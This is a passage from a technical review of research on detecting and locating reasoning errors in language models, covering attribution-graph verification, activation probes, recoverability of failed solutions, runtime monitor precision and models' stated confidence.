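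*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) tests whether such errors show up in how the parts of a model influence one another. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), looks for an anomaly signal by mapping these influences for each reasoning step, summarising the map as a set of numbers, and using them to classify the step as right or wrong.

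### From a reasoning step to a graph

The method starts by replacing the model's MLP blocks, whose individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things. The replacement is a transcoder, which imitates an MLP block using a much larger number of units, called features, with only a few active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

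z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP block, z lists the activation of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises differences from the real block's output, and the second penalises feature activity. The resulting features are often easy to interpret. One feature in GPT-2 small responds mainly to the endings of Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski". In a larger model, the researchers recognised a pattern in 41 of 50 randomly chosen features.

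Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP block in Llama. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active, instead of penalising activity.

The next step is to trace which features influenced the output. At a single token position, the direct influence of feature i on feature j in a later layer is

z_i (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the vector that feature i adds to the residual stream and e_j is the vector that feature j uses to read from it. If z_i is 3 and the product of the two vectors is 0.5, feature i contributes 1.5 to feature j's input. A similar formula covers influence that passes through attention heads. Starting from the most probable next tokens, the algorithm finds the features that contributed most to them, then the features that contributed most to those, and so on back to the input.

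The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible next tokens, and its links show how strongly one node influenced another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers used such graphs to study how a model handles individual prompts. Zhao and colleagues instead keep the parts of each graph that account for most of the influence, for example 80%, and calculate three groups of numbers:

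- **Overall statistics**, such as the number of active features and the entropy of the next token.
- **Feature statistics**, such as how active and influential the features are and which layers they are in.
- **Shape statistics**, such as the density of links and the length of the shortest path from input to output.

Finally, they train a classifier on these numbers, using steps labelled right or wrong. It combines many small decision trees.

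### Detection results

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K's school math problems. The table compares it with the best of ten baselines on each measure. The last two columns show how many correct steps a detector would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of the errors.

| Task | Steps labelled wrong | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, CRV | Correct steps flagged, best baseline | Correct steps flagged, CRV |
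|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 88% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 63% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 86% | 80% |

CRV did best on every measure, but only the arithmetic result is strong. The Boolean result is also uncertain, because the test set had only about 50 wrong steps. The best classifier depends on the task. Logistic regression on the same numbers scored only 0.895 on arithmetic but slightly beat CRV's usual classifier on the other two tasks. A random forest, which also combines decision trees, scored 0.930 on arithmetic but 0.617 on Boolean expressions.

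These results depend on the step labels, which came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, as a second check, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to write the simplified expression after each step, and a program compared its value with the original's. After "3 + 5 = 8" in (3+5)*2, for instance, the model should write 8*2. The researchers kept only steps on which both checks agreed. They also dropped everything after the first wrong step in a solution, since a later calculation can be correct in itself but use a wrong number.

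This filtering seems to have removed most of the errors. The model got about 9,250 of the 40,000 arithmetic expressions wrong, and each of those solutions must contain a first error, yet the dataset has only about 1,900 wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous errors were more likely to be removed. CRV may therefore be less accurate on the full range of errors, and the real error rate is probably higher than 1.2%.

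The GSM8K labels have a different problem, because they rely on the judge alone. The model solved 1,000 of the 1,319 problems and got 319 wrong, but the judge found a wrong step in about 580 solutions, so at least 250 of those solutions must have reached the right answer. Some may contain real errors that did not affect the result, but the judge probably mislabeled others, which would limit how well any detector could score.

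### Why the probes scored near chance

Two of the baselines, a linear probe and a small neural network, were trained to predict whether a step was right. On arithmetic, both had an AUROC of only 0.54. Most of the detectors that Sun and colleagues built for three-digit sums were more than 90% accurate. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

The two studies' probes read the activations at different positions. Sun and colleagues used the equals sign, where the model is about to write the result, while Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a step. If only one token in a 15-token step carries the useful information, averaging shrinks that information to a fifteenth of its size and mixes it with unrelated variation from the other 14. A probe on the last token did slightly worse than the averaged one, but the last token comes after the model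 has started writing the result, so this comparison does not show how well a probe at the equals sign would work.

The two studies also differ in which layers were useful. Sun and colleagues' detectors worked only in late layers. Zhao and colleagues tried every layer, and their best arithmetic probes used layers 9 and 12 of 32. For the Boolean and GSM8K tasks, their best results came from the token embeddings, which the model's layers have not yet processed, so those probes could only detect which tokens a step contained.

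The labels also cover different errors. Sun and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if its first digit was wrong. Zhao and colleagues' labels include mistakes such as doing operations in the wrong order. Paired probes, which compare the printed digit with the correct one, would not flag "7 * 14 = 98" because the arithmetic is correct. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many errors are of this kind.

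Different error rates make the reported accuracies hard to compare. A detector that never flagged an error would be 50% accurate on Sun and colleagues' data, where half of the answers were wrong, and 98.8% accurate on Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic steps. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are in the test set, so their rarity there can't explain a score of 0.54. Rarity in the training data might matter more, since the linear probe had 4,096 weights to fit and only about 1,500 wrong arithmetic steps to learn from. But Sun and colleagues trained their detectors on just 560 sums, so a shortage of errors is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

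Predicting correctness directly, instead of comparing two digits, is probably not the main problem either, since one of Sun and colleagues' detectors was also a single neural network trained on right and wrong answers.

The results so far show that CRV beats probes that use averaged activations, but not that it beats probes in general. Neither study ran the tests that would decide this, which are paired probes at the equals sign on Zhao and colleagues' steps and CRV on three-digit sums.

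### What the classifier responds to

To find out which numbers matter most, Zhao and colleagues removed one group at a time and retrained the arithmetic classifier.

| Statistics used | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.925 | 37% |
| Without overall statistics | 0.896 | 45% |
| Without feature statistics | 0.883 | 49% |
| Without shape statistics | 0.909 | 39% |

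The shape of the graph contributes least, even though CRV is based on the idea that errors have a distinctive structure. The activity and influence of the features contribute more.

When the researchers plotted the GSM8K graphs in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense group within the wider range of right ones, so they did not stand out as outliers. Some right steps lay in a region with hardly any wrong ones, so the graphs might be more useful for confirming that a step is right than for detecting that it is wrong.

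By default, Zhao and colleagues trace the graph at the last token of the step, where the model is predicting the next token. The graph therefore does not directly show how the model calculated the step's result, and may instead reflect the model's response to a mistake already in the text.

In another test, they traced the graph just before the model began the step. The AUROC fell to 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.687 on Boolean expressions, but stayed at 0.703 on GSM8K. All three scores still beat the best baselines. Much of the signal is therefore available before the model makes the mistake.

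Such a forecast could be based on the difficulty of the step. CRV still outperformed the baselines when the researchers looked separately at arithmetic expressions with five, seven and ten operators, so the length of the original expression does not fully explain its advantage. But none of the baselines uses only simple features of the text, such as the position of the step or how much of the expression remains. On GSM8K, the judge was instructed to mark introductory phrases and accurate restatements as correct, so a classifier could score above chance partly by distinguishing those from calculations.

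### Error patterns differ between tasks

Zhao and colleagues also trained the classifier on one task and tested it on the others. The table shows the AUROC for each combination.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
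| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

Most of the signal disappears on a new task. The classifier trained on Boolean expressions did worse than guessing on GSM8K, so it tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Transfer between Boolean and arithmetic expressions was better, and in one direction it beat the best baseline.

The format of the problem may matter as much as the type of reasoning. GSM8K solutions are largely arithmetic, but the arithmetic classifier barely worked on them. The Boolean and arithmetic tasks involve different operations, but in both the model has to simplify an expression with nested parentheses.

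Training on all three tasks gave good results on arithmetic and GSM8K but lowered the score on Boolean expressions by about 0.11. One classifier can therefore cover several tasks if its training data include labelled errors from each. Zhao and colleagues tested only one model, so we don't know whether the patterns carry over to others.

### Two corrected errors

A graph links each prediction to particular features, which researchers can change. CRV flagged the step "7 * 14 = 98", and the researchers traced the problem to an unusually active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they held this feature at zero, the model wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and reached the correct answer, 147.

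In the second case, the model was evaluating (-(5+(4*9))). It correctly reached 41 inside the parentheses but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. This time, Zhao and colleagues amplified a multiplication feature just before the subtraction step, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 to get −41.

The researchers report only these two cases, without a success rate or a comparison with changes to other features. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, so suppressing it may do little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely. They also knew which operation was right when they chose each change. The cases show that these features can influence which operation the model chooses, but not that the patterns CRV detects cause errors in general.

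### Graphs of failures on realistic tasks

Most tasks that people give to language models are much more complex than expressions with a handful of operators. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used attribution to study failures on four standard benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. The method takes the difference between the model's scores for the wrong token and a correct alternative, then traces that difference back through the model. It needs no transcoders and can handle prompts of more than 10,000 tokens.

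In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote one after "In the land of thy golden halls". The tracing showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not make the comma less likely in this model, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

Only about a fifth of the 926 failures were suitable for this analysis. It required a single token that would put the model back on a correct path if it replaced the wrong one, and Tan and colleagues could not find one for most failures. Even among the suitable cases, a substantial share of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. For example, the model continued "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" with 0 instead of 1, and the graph did not show why. Tan and colleagues suggest that their graphs are too coarse for numerical errors, because each node represents the whole vector at one token and layer.

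The 23 cases that needed a graph did not fall into clear types of failure. Grouping them by how influence built up through the layers gave different results from grouping them by where the influence came from, which suggests that sorting errors by cause would be difficult. The sample is small and contains no correct answers, so it can't show whether graphs can separate right answers from wrong ones. Because the method requires the correct token, it can explain known errors but not detect new ones.

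In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared right and wrong answers that Llama 3 8B gave using retrieved documents. They built graphs of the model's computation for 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three benchmarks. The graphs of right answers had longer chains of influence and denser links, while a few nodes dominated the graphs of wrong answers. A detector trained on these graphs was 11.5% more accurate on average than asking the model whether its answer was correct. The study used no other baseline, so it does not show whether the graphs add anything to token probabilities or a probe.

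In the same study, Guo and colleagues strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents in early layers, and made a related change in later ones. On 667 questions with both useful and distracting documents, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This is broader evidence than the two corrected expressions, but the researchers applied the change to every question, so it does not show that a detector can identify where to intervene.

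### The cost of building the graphs

Zhao and colleagues estimate that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computing than methods based on outputs or simple probes, and they rule it out as a practical verifier in its current form. They trained the transcoders on 32 Nvidia H200 chips, and a different model would need its own transcoders. After that training, CRV still has to build a new graph for every reasoning step.

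A version that uses less compute might leave out the graph. Some of the statistics, such as the number of active features in each layer, need only the transcoders, and the feature statistics were the most useful group on arithmetic. However, Zhao and colleagues calculated most of these statistics after using the graph to select the influential features, and they did not test how much of the signal would remain without that selection.

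## Multi-step reasoning: noticing an error, predicting failure and finding the step

Zhao and colleagues judged reasoning steps one at a time and dropped every step after the first mistake. In a long solution the later steps matter too, because a model can ignore an early mistake, repair it or carry it through to the answer. Probes perform very differently depending on whether they are used to detect that something is wrong, to predict a wrong final answer, or to find the step that made the solution fail.

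### Planted errors in arithmetic chains

Goel and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with two to four steps. For 500 problems, it produced 500 correct chains and 900 in which one step has a wrong result. The wrong result might be one too high or ten times too high, use the wrong unit, come from the wrong operation (3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3), or take a percentage the wrong way round (80% instead of 20%). Later steps continue from the wrong result.

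The model receives these steps as its own earlier replies and has to continue from them, but a program wrote the wrong number into the context. The probe therefore has to detect an error that the model has read, before any calculation inside the model has failed.

The researchers trained linear probes to tell chains with a planted error from correct ones, then scored them in two ways:

detection AUROC = P(a chain with an error scores higher than a correct chain)

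failure AUROC = P(a chain whose answer the error spoiled scores higher than another chain with an error)

An error "spoils" an answer if the model is right without the error and wrong with it. The table shows both scores for probes at the last token, along with the best detection score from the model's output probabilities.

| Model | Detection, probe | Detection, best output signal | Failure prediction, probe |
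|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The gap between detecting an error and predicting its effect is understandable. Every chain in the second comparison contains an error, so a probe that gives all of them a high score provides little basis for ranking them.

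The models' stated confidence did not help identify errors either. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers given with very high confidence were wrong about as often as those given with very low confidence.

### How much the failure score can show

The evidence on failure prediction is thinner than the evidence on detection. Goel and colleagues report 258 outputs per model across three conditions, which corresponds to 86 problems. The standard models solved only 23% to 31% of these without a planted error, so a planted error could spoil at most 27 correct answers per model. With 27 spoiled answers and 59 others, guessing would give an AUROC between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of tests. Five results close to 0.5 make a strong relationship unlikely, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed.

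The thinking mode results are a poor test of reasoning models because Qwen3-4B's replies in that mode averaged only 90 tokens, so it may not have had room to finish thinking. Thinking mode lowered its accuracy from 29.1% to 12.8% on correct chains and from 27.9% to 1.2% on chains with errors.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers trained the probe to detect errors, not to predict failure, so the same activations might still contain information about failure.

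Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained separate probes to detect damaged prompts and to predict which of them a model would answer wrongly. They damaged prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words or by inserting irrelevant sentences, and gave them to five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The damage probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. The failure probes reached 0.75 to 0.80 using only the first layer's output at the end of the prompt.

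Predicting failure is harder than detecting damage, but still possible. The scores of 0.75 to 0.80 probably partly reflect how badly each prompt was damaged, since Garg and Beck pooled light and heavy damage when calculating them. Flagging the riskiest tenth of prompts would catch 16% to 33% of the failures, depending on the model, and 58% to 77% of the flagged prompts would end in failure. That could be good enough for deciding which prompts to check first.

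### What the probe notices

Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, to check whether it had only learned to recognize particular types. Detection scores stayed above 0.91 for every model and every type. They were perfect for wrong units and for numbers ten times too large, and usually lowest for results off by one. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the scores by at most 0.003.

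They conclude that the probe detects corruption in an abstract sense, but one of their results casts doubt on this. When they averaged the activations over the whole prompt, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B already reached about 0.91 on the token embeddings (layer 0), which contain information only about which tokens are in the prompt.

At the last token, by contrast, the layer 0 score is exactly 0.5, because the embedding of that token contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. The score rises by about 0.4 after a single layer, as we would expect if attention heads simply bring information about the earlier tokens to that position. Goel and colleagues instead take the layer 0 score as evidence that the signal comes from computation.

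The tokens alone might reveal an off-by-one error. The templates draw their prices, rates and percentages from fixed sets, so correct intermediate results may often be round numbers, and adding one would make them less round. A probe trained on only the written numbers, without the model's activations, would be a good test of this. The jump from 0.91 to 0.99 in later layers might still come from the model comparing the number with the step that produced it.

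Goel and colleagues also predicted, before running the experiment, that a persistent alarm would be a better sign of failure than a strong one. They measured persistence as the share of steps in a chain at which the probe score exceeded the alarm threshold, and strength as the highest score in the chain. Neither measure separated spoiled answers from the rest in any model. The wrong number stays in the context whether or not the model goes on to use it, so a probe that detects its presence should keep giving high scores even when the model recovers.

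### Three responses to an alarm

When the probe raised an alarm, Goel and colleagues tried three responses. The first adds an instruction to recheck the work. The second deletes the previous step and has the model rewrite it. The third, "branch-and-pick", samples four versions of the next step and keeps the one with the lowest probe score. The table totals their results for 65 chains with planted errors on Qwen2.5-3B.

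| Response | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to recheck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the previous step | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Goel and colleagues are inconsistent about which response is safe. In the introduction, they call branch-and-pick the only one that never breaks a right answer. In the abstract, they limit this claim to Llama-3.1-8B, where branch-and-pick rescued four answers and broke none, and they warn in the ethics statement that it breaks answers "at a small but non-zero rate". The counts support the warning, since branch-and-pick broke at least one right answer on Qwen2.5-3B. Only the request to recheck broke no answers on that model, but it also rescued none.

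The numbers also don't show that branch-and-pick works. If it were equally likely to rescue or break an answer, a result at least as lopsided as four to one would occur in 38% of experiments, and four to zero in 13%. Branch-and-pick also required roughly ten times as much computation. Rewriting the previous step had the larger net gain on Qwen2.5-3B, but 21 to 16 could easily be chance as well.

Results by error type suggest that the best response depends on the mistake. When the unit was wrong, rewriting the step corrected seven answers and spoiled one, but when the percentage was the wrong way round, it corrected two and spoiled four. Each type had only 9 to 16 chains, so this is just a lead for further research.

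The probe raised an alarm in 96% to 100% of chains before the model rewrote the step and in only 32% to 39% afterwards, but accuracy hardly improved. One reason must be that these models fail most of the problems anyway, and removing a planted error can only help when the model would have got the answer right without it. For the same reason, this experiment is weak evidence about how well an alarm would work on a model that is usually correct.

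A calculator could check the equations in these chains, so a probe for corrupted context would be more useful when earlier steps are in ordinary prose. Even then, a detection would be a reason to review those steps and would not show whether the answer is wrong.

### Errors the model made itself

Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and measured how often 14 models without special reasoning training still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the relative loss when the error is in the model's reply:

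blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Tsui found that models could recognise errors in text they were given but mostly failed to correct the same errors in their own text. The average blind spot, meaning the relative drop in success rate between the two cases, was about 65%. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in text it is given and 28% in its own has a blind spot of that size.

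Natural mistakes were harder to catch. When Tsui put errors that models had made into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to recognise some of the missed errors, no matter where they appeared. A probe trained on planted errors has mostly learned from mistakes that the model had the knowledge to avoid, so its accuracy may not carry over to natural ones.

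Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on errors that models made themselves while solving competition mathematics problems. A linear probe on the last token of the finished solution predicted whether the answer was wrong. On 200 new problems, the AUROC was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Scores therefore vary much more for a model's own errors than for planted ones, where they were near-perfect.

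Problem difficulty explains part of the signal but apparently not all of it. When a model attempted the same problem several times and got it right only sometimes, its wrong solutions had higher error scores on average than its correct ones. This held in four standard models, though the difference was tiny in Qwen2.5-14B. In the reasoning model, the correct solutions had higher scores on average, but that result is based on only 14 problems.

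The probe also predicted failure early. After the first step of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions, it reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that counted the words in that step. Yuan and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that the model's internal states contain information that its text doesn't reveal. However, counting words is a weak baseline, and a better text classifier might close much of the gap.

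The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve answers. With 12 solutions per problem, choosing the one with the lowest error score gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, while choosing the most common answer gave 75%. Having the model retry just its wrong answers raised accuracy only from 60% to 61%. Better detection would not have helped in this last test, because the researchers already knew which answers were wrong.

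A different kind of detector had the same problem. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) turned a model's written reasoning into a small program and checked whether the program predicted the model's answer to a slightly changed question. Replacing the flagged answers raised the number of correct answers from 367 to 375 out of 1,319, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When a solution becomes unrecoverable

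Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* that some wrong answers are due to chance and disappear when the model tries again, while others persist however many times it tries. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) asked whether activations distinguish these two kinds of failure. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode. Each model wrote 144,000 solutions to a set of 35,854 hard mathematics problems.

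They divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. To find out whether a wrong solution could still have been saved at step t, they cut it off there, had the model continue from that point 8 or 16 times, and counted the correct answers. The share of correct continuations estimates V(t), the chance of success from that point. They then took the highest value at that step or any later one:

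V*(t) = max of V(t), V(t + 1), …, V(T)

where T is the last step. A solution becomes unrecoverable at the first step where V* is 0.1 or less.

Suppose the numbers of correct continuations out of eight are 5, 4, 0, 3, 0 and 0 for steps 0 to 5, where step 0 is the bare problem. All eight continuations fail at step 2, but the solution is still recoverable because three succeed from step 3. The values of V* are 0.63, 0.50, 0.38, 0.38, 0 and 0, so the solution becomes unrecoverable at step 4.

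This gives three types of wrong answer. In a capability gap, V* is already 0.1 or less at step 0. In a near miss, V* never falls that low, so another attempt from the last step might still succeed. In the remaining cases, the solution is recoverable until one particular step but not afterwards. The researchers call these cases PITs, though "single-step failures" is a plainer name.

The labels depend on the procedure. Each continuation could have at most 4,096 tokens, while the original solutions could have about 16,000, so some problems may count as capability gaps because the model ran out of tokens. Subhnil and colleagues used half as many continuations per step in a separate set of 4B solutions. Of the 815 single-step failures in that set that also had labels from the main one, 84 received a different type in the two sets.

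The step defined this way can also differ from the first incorrect statement, because a model can recover from a false statement by correcting it later. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) reports that a detector based on activations beats other detectors at finding the first incorrect step, but the version that works without labels didn't transfer reliably to other models and datasets.

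### Which wrong answers the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues trained a "confidence probe" to predict whether the model's final answer was correct. The probe is a small transformer that reads layers 23 and 24 of the model at one position per step. It achieved an AUROC of 0.81 for both models.

The researchers compared the confidence probe with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model verifies or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how long the sentences are. This classifier scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe must outscore it by at least 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and the confidence probe did so by less than 0.04. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the classifier by about the same amount, so the activations contribute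 something, but the text is the better starting point for detecting such solutions.

The table shows how common each type of wrong answer was and how many the probe missed. A miss is a wrong answer that the probe rated at least 50% likely to be right.

| Type of wrong answer | Share of wrong answers, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of wrong answers, 8B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 72% | 53% | 80% |
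| Single-step failure | 39% | 71% | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 49% | 9% | 47% |

At this cutoff, the alarm would catch fewer than a quarter of the 8B model's wrong answers. Most solutions are correct, so the probe's predicted chance of success starts high and rarely drops below 50%. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, and Subhnil and colleagues don't report that trade-off.

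After accounting for solution length, answer position, problem difficulty and the initial chance of success, single-step failures in the 8B model were still 12.5 percentage points more likely to be missed than near misses. In the 4B model the difference shrank to 3.7 points, below the 8 points set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest.

These misses are surprising in light of what such a probe should learn. Subhnil and colleagues prove that the ideal probe trained on final answers outputs

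g(h) = E[V(t) | h]

where h is everything the probe reads up to step t. If h kept all the relevant information, the output would equal the model's actual chance of success from that point. At the end of a single-step failure, that chance is 0.1 or less, yet the probe put it at 0.5 or more in 81% of cases. Near misses, which still had a better chance, got lower scores.

An indexing error may explain part of this. Because of it, the researchers often read activations up to 512 tokens too early in the text. For about half of the solutions, the activations meant to represent the last step came from an earlier one.

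The probe's training also matters. A second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations from wrong solutions, scored single-step failures below near misses, the reverse of the first probe's order. It also differed from the first in design and training schedule, but both read the same activations, so the activations alone can't explain which failures a probe misses.

The right response depends on the type of failure. An operator can retry after a near miss, go back to before the bad step after a single-step failure, and use a stronger model or a different tool for a capability gap. A classifier using transcoder features separated capability gaps from single-step failures with an AUROC of 0.72 in the 8B model, compared with 0.67 for the best method without activations. But it was trained and tested only on finished solutions labelled wrong, so an operator would first need another way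 to detect that a solution is wrong.

### Finding the step

To go back to the right place, a monitor has to find the failing step. These steps tend to come late, typically about 70% of the way through a 4B solution and 75% through an 8B one. That makes a very simple guess possible:

predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded

where L is the number of steps and f is one number fitted to other solutions. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 of a solution with 21 steps. Subhnil and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the true one. That is generous, since five steps cover at least 2,000 tokens.

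For the 4B model, a probe trained to find the failing step using the whole solution was right on 46.3% of 2,289 new single-step failures, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. Across ten training runs, the probe never beat the rule. For the 8B model, the only probe tested was one that estimates the chance of success at each step. It found the failing step 43% of the time at best, compared with 50% for the rule.

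The activations may still contain information about the failing step. The probe and the length rule disagreed on about a third of the solutions, and each was right about equally often. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points with one way of weighting the training data, but with another the gain was 1.7 points and could have been due to chance. The researchers suspect that labels based on so few continuations are too noisy for a probe to show a clear advantage.

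A monitor tracking the confidence score as the model writes would detect almost no change at the failing step. In the 8B model, the predicted chance of success was 3.5 percentage points lower at the failing step than at the other steps of the same solution, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps of a similar depth.

### Why the text so far may not be enough

Even a perfect probe might not be able to identify the failing step when it happens, because V* depends on later steps. Suppose the chance of success after some step is 5%. One continuation in ten contains an idea that raises the chance to 50%, and in the other nine the chance falls to zero. If the idea doesn't appear, the solution was lost at that step, but if it appears and the final answer is still wrong, the solution was still recoverable after that step.

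Up to that step, both solutions have the same text and activations, so a probe that reads only the past must give them the same score. Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that no probe, however it is designed or trained, can determine V* exactly from the text so far unless V* has the same value in every wrong solution that begins with that text. A probe can still estimate the probability that the solution has been lost, which may be enough to trigger a check.

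This argument doesn't explain the results against the length rule. The probe that pointed to a step had access to the whole solution, and the researchers did not measure how much V* varies between continuations.

Running the continuations works better, at least in a favourable test. Using stored results for the 4B model, Subhnil and colleagues searched each solution by checking every second step and then narrowing the interval. The search came within two steps of the labelled step for 80.4% of single-step failures, after checking 6.6 points per solution. The labels came from the same stored results, so accuracy would probably be lower on fresh continuations. The search needs at least four continuations per point, or about 26 for each wrong answer, and scoring them requires knowing the right answer.

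## From probe to runtime monitor

A runtime monitor has to work without the right answer, because the operator doesn't have it while the model is working for a user. The monitor reads activations that the model computes anyway, turns them into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm then has to trigger a response that does more good than harm.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, define such a monitor for robots, and the definition also fits language models. At each moment t, the monitor computes a score s from everything up to that point. It fires at

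T = the first t at which s > δ

where δ is the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the monitor fires at any point, and the detection time is the average T in the failed runs it catches. Lowering δ brings alarms forward but sets off more of them in successful runs. Neither measure counts the failures the monitor misses, so an operator also needs to know what share it catches.

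An operator can set the false-alarm rate using only successful runs, for example by scoring them and choosing a threshold that 5% exceed. To measure the share of failures caught at that threshold, the operator also needs to collect and label some failures.

### One correct alarm in forty

Suppose a model writes 10,000 reasoning steps, of which 100 are wrong. A detector catches 95% of the errors and flags 37% of the correct steps, the rates that Zhao and colleagues' graph method reached on arithmetic. It catches 95 errors and raises 0.37 × 9,900 ≈ 3,660 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

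95 / (95 + 3,660) ≈ 2.5%

or about one in 40. This detector has an AUROC of 0.925, which sounds much better.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Precision, like F1, depends on how often the model fails. With 1,000 wrong steps instead of 100, 22% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A monitor therefore looks better on tasks that the model often gets wrong than it does on the reliable models that people are most likely to use.

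### Stated confidence at the first error

It would be simpler to prompt the model to state its confidence. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. After every step of a mathematics solution, the model wrote one percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence that everything so far was right. Claude Opus 5.5 then identified the first wrong step, using a reference solution but without seeing the percentages. On a benchmark with human labels, Claude had picked exactly the right step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions.

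The models made errors in 2,017 solutions. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the solution so far was still between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at that step in 8.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in at most 1.6% for the others.

Theron also compared steps at the same position in different solutions. Stated confidence separated sound steps from those at or after the first error with an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.561. Ranking all steps by their number alone gave 0.69 to 0.74, partly because the labeling counts every step after an error as off track.

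The two percentages are also inconsistent. If three steps are each 95% likely to be right given the ones before, the chance that all three are right is 86%, but the models mostly just repeated their figure for the latest step. Theron did not analyse token probabilities or activations, so an internal sign could still have been present at these errors.

### When doubt does more harm than good

Theron then set the model's confidence percentages from outside, as a monitor might. The experiment cut solutions off after either the first wrong step or a sound step at a similar depth, set both percentages to either 10% or 95%, and had the model continue. In half of the tests, the prompt also told the model to re-examine earlier steps if its confidence in the solution so far was below 50%.

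The table shows how the low figures changed the share of correct final answers, in percentage points, compared with the high ones.

| Model | Told to re-examine | Gain after a wrong step | Loss after a sound step | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
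| Mistral-7B | No | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | No | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If a share π of the alarms is correct, the average change in accuracy per alarm is

π × gain − (1 − π) × loss

which is positive only when

π > loss / (gain + loss)

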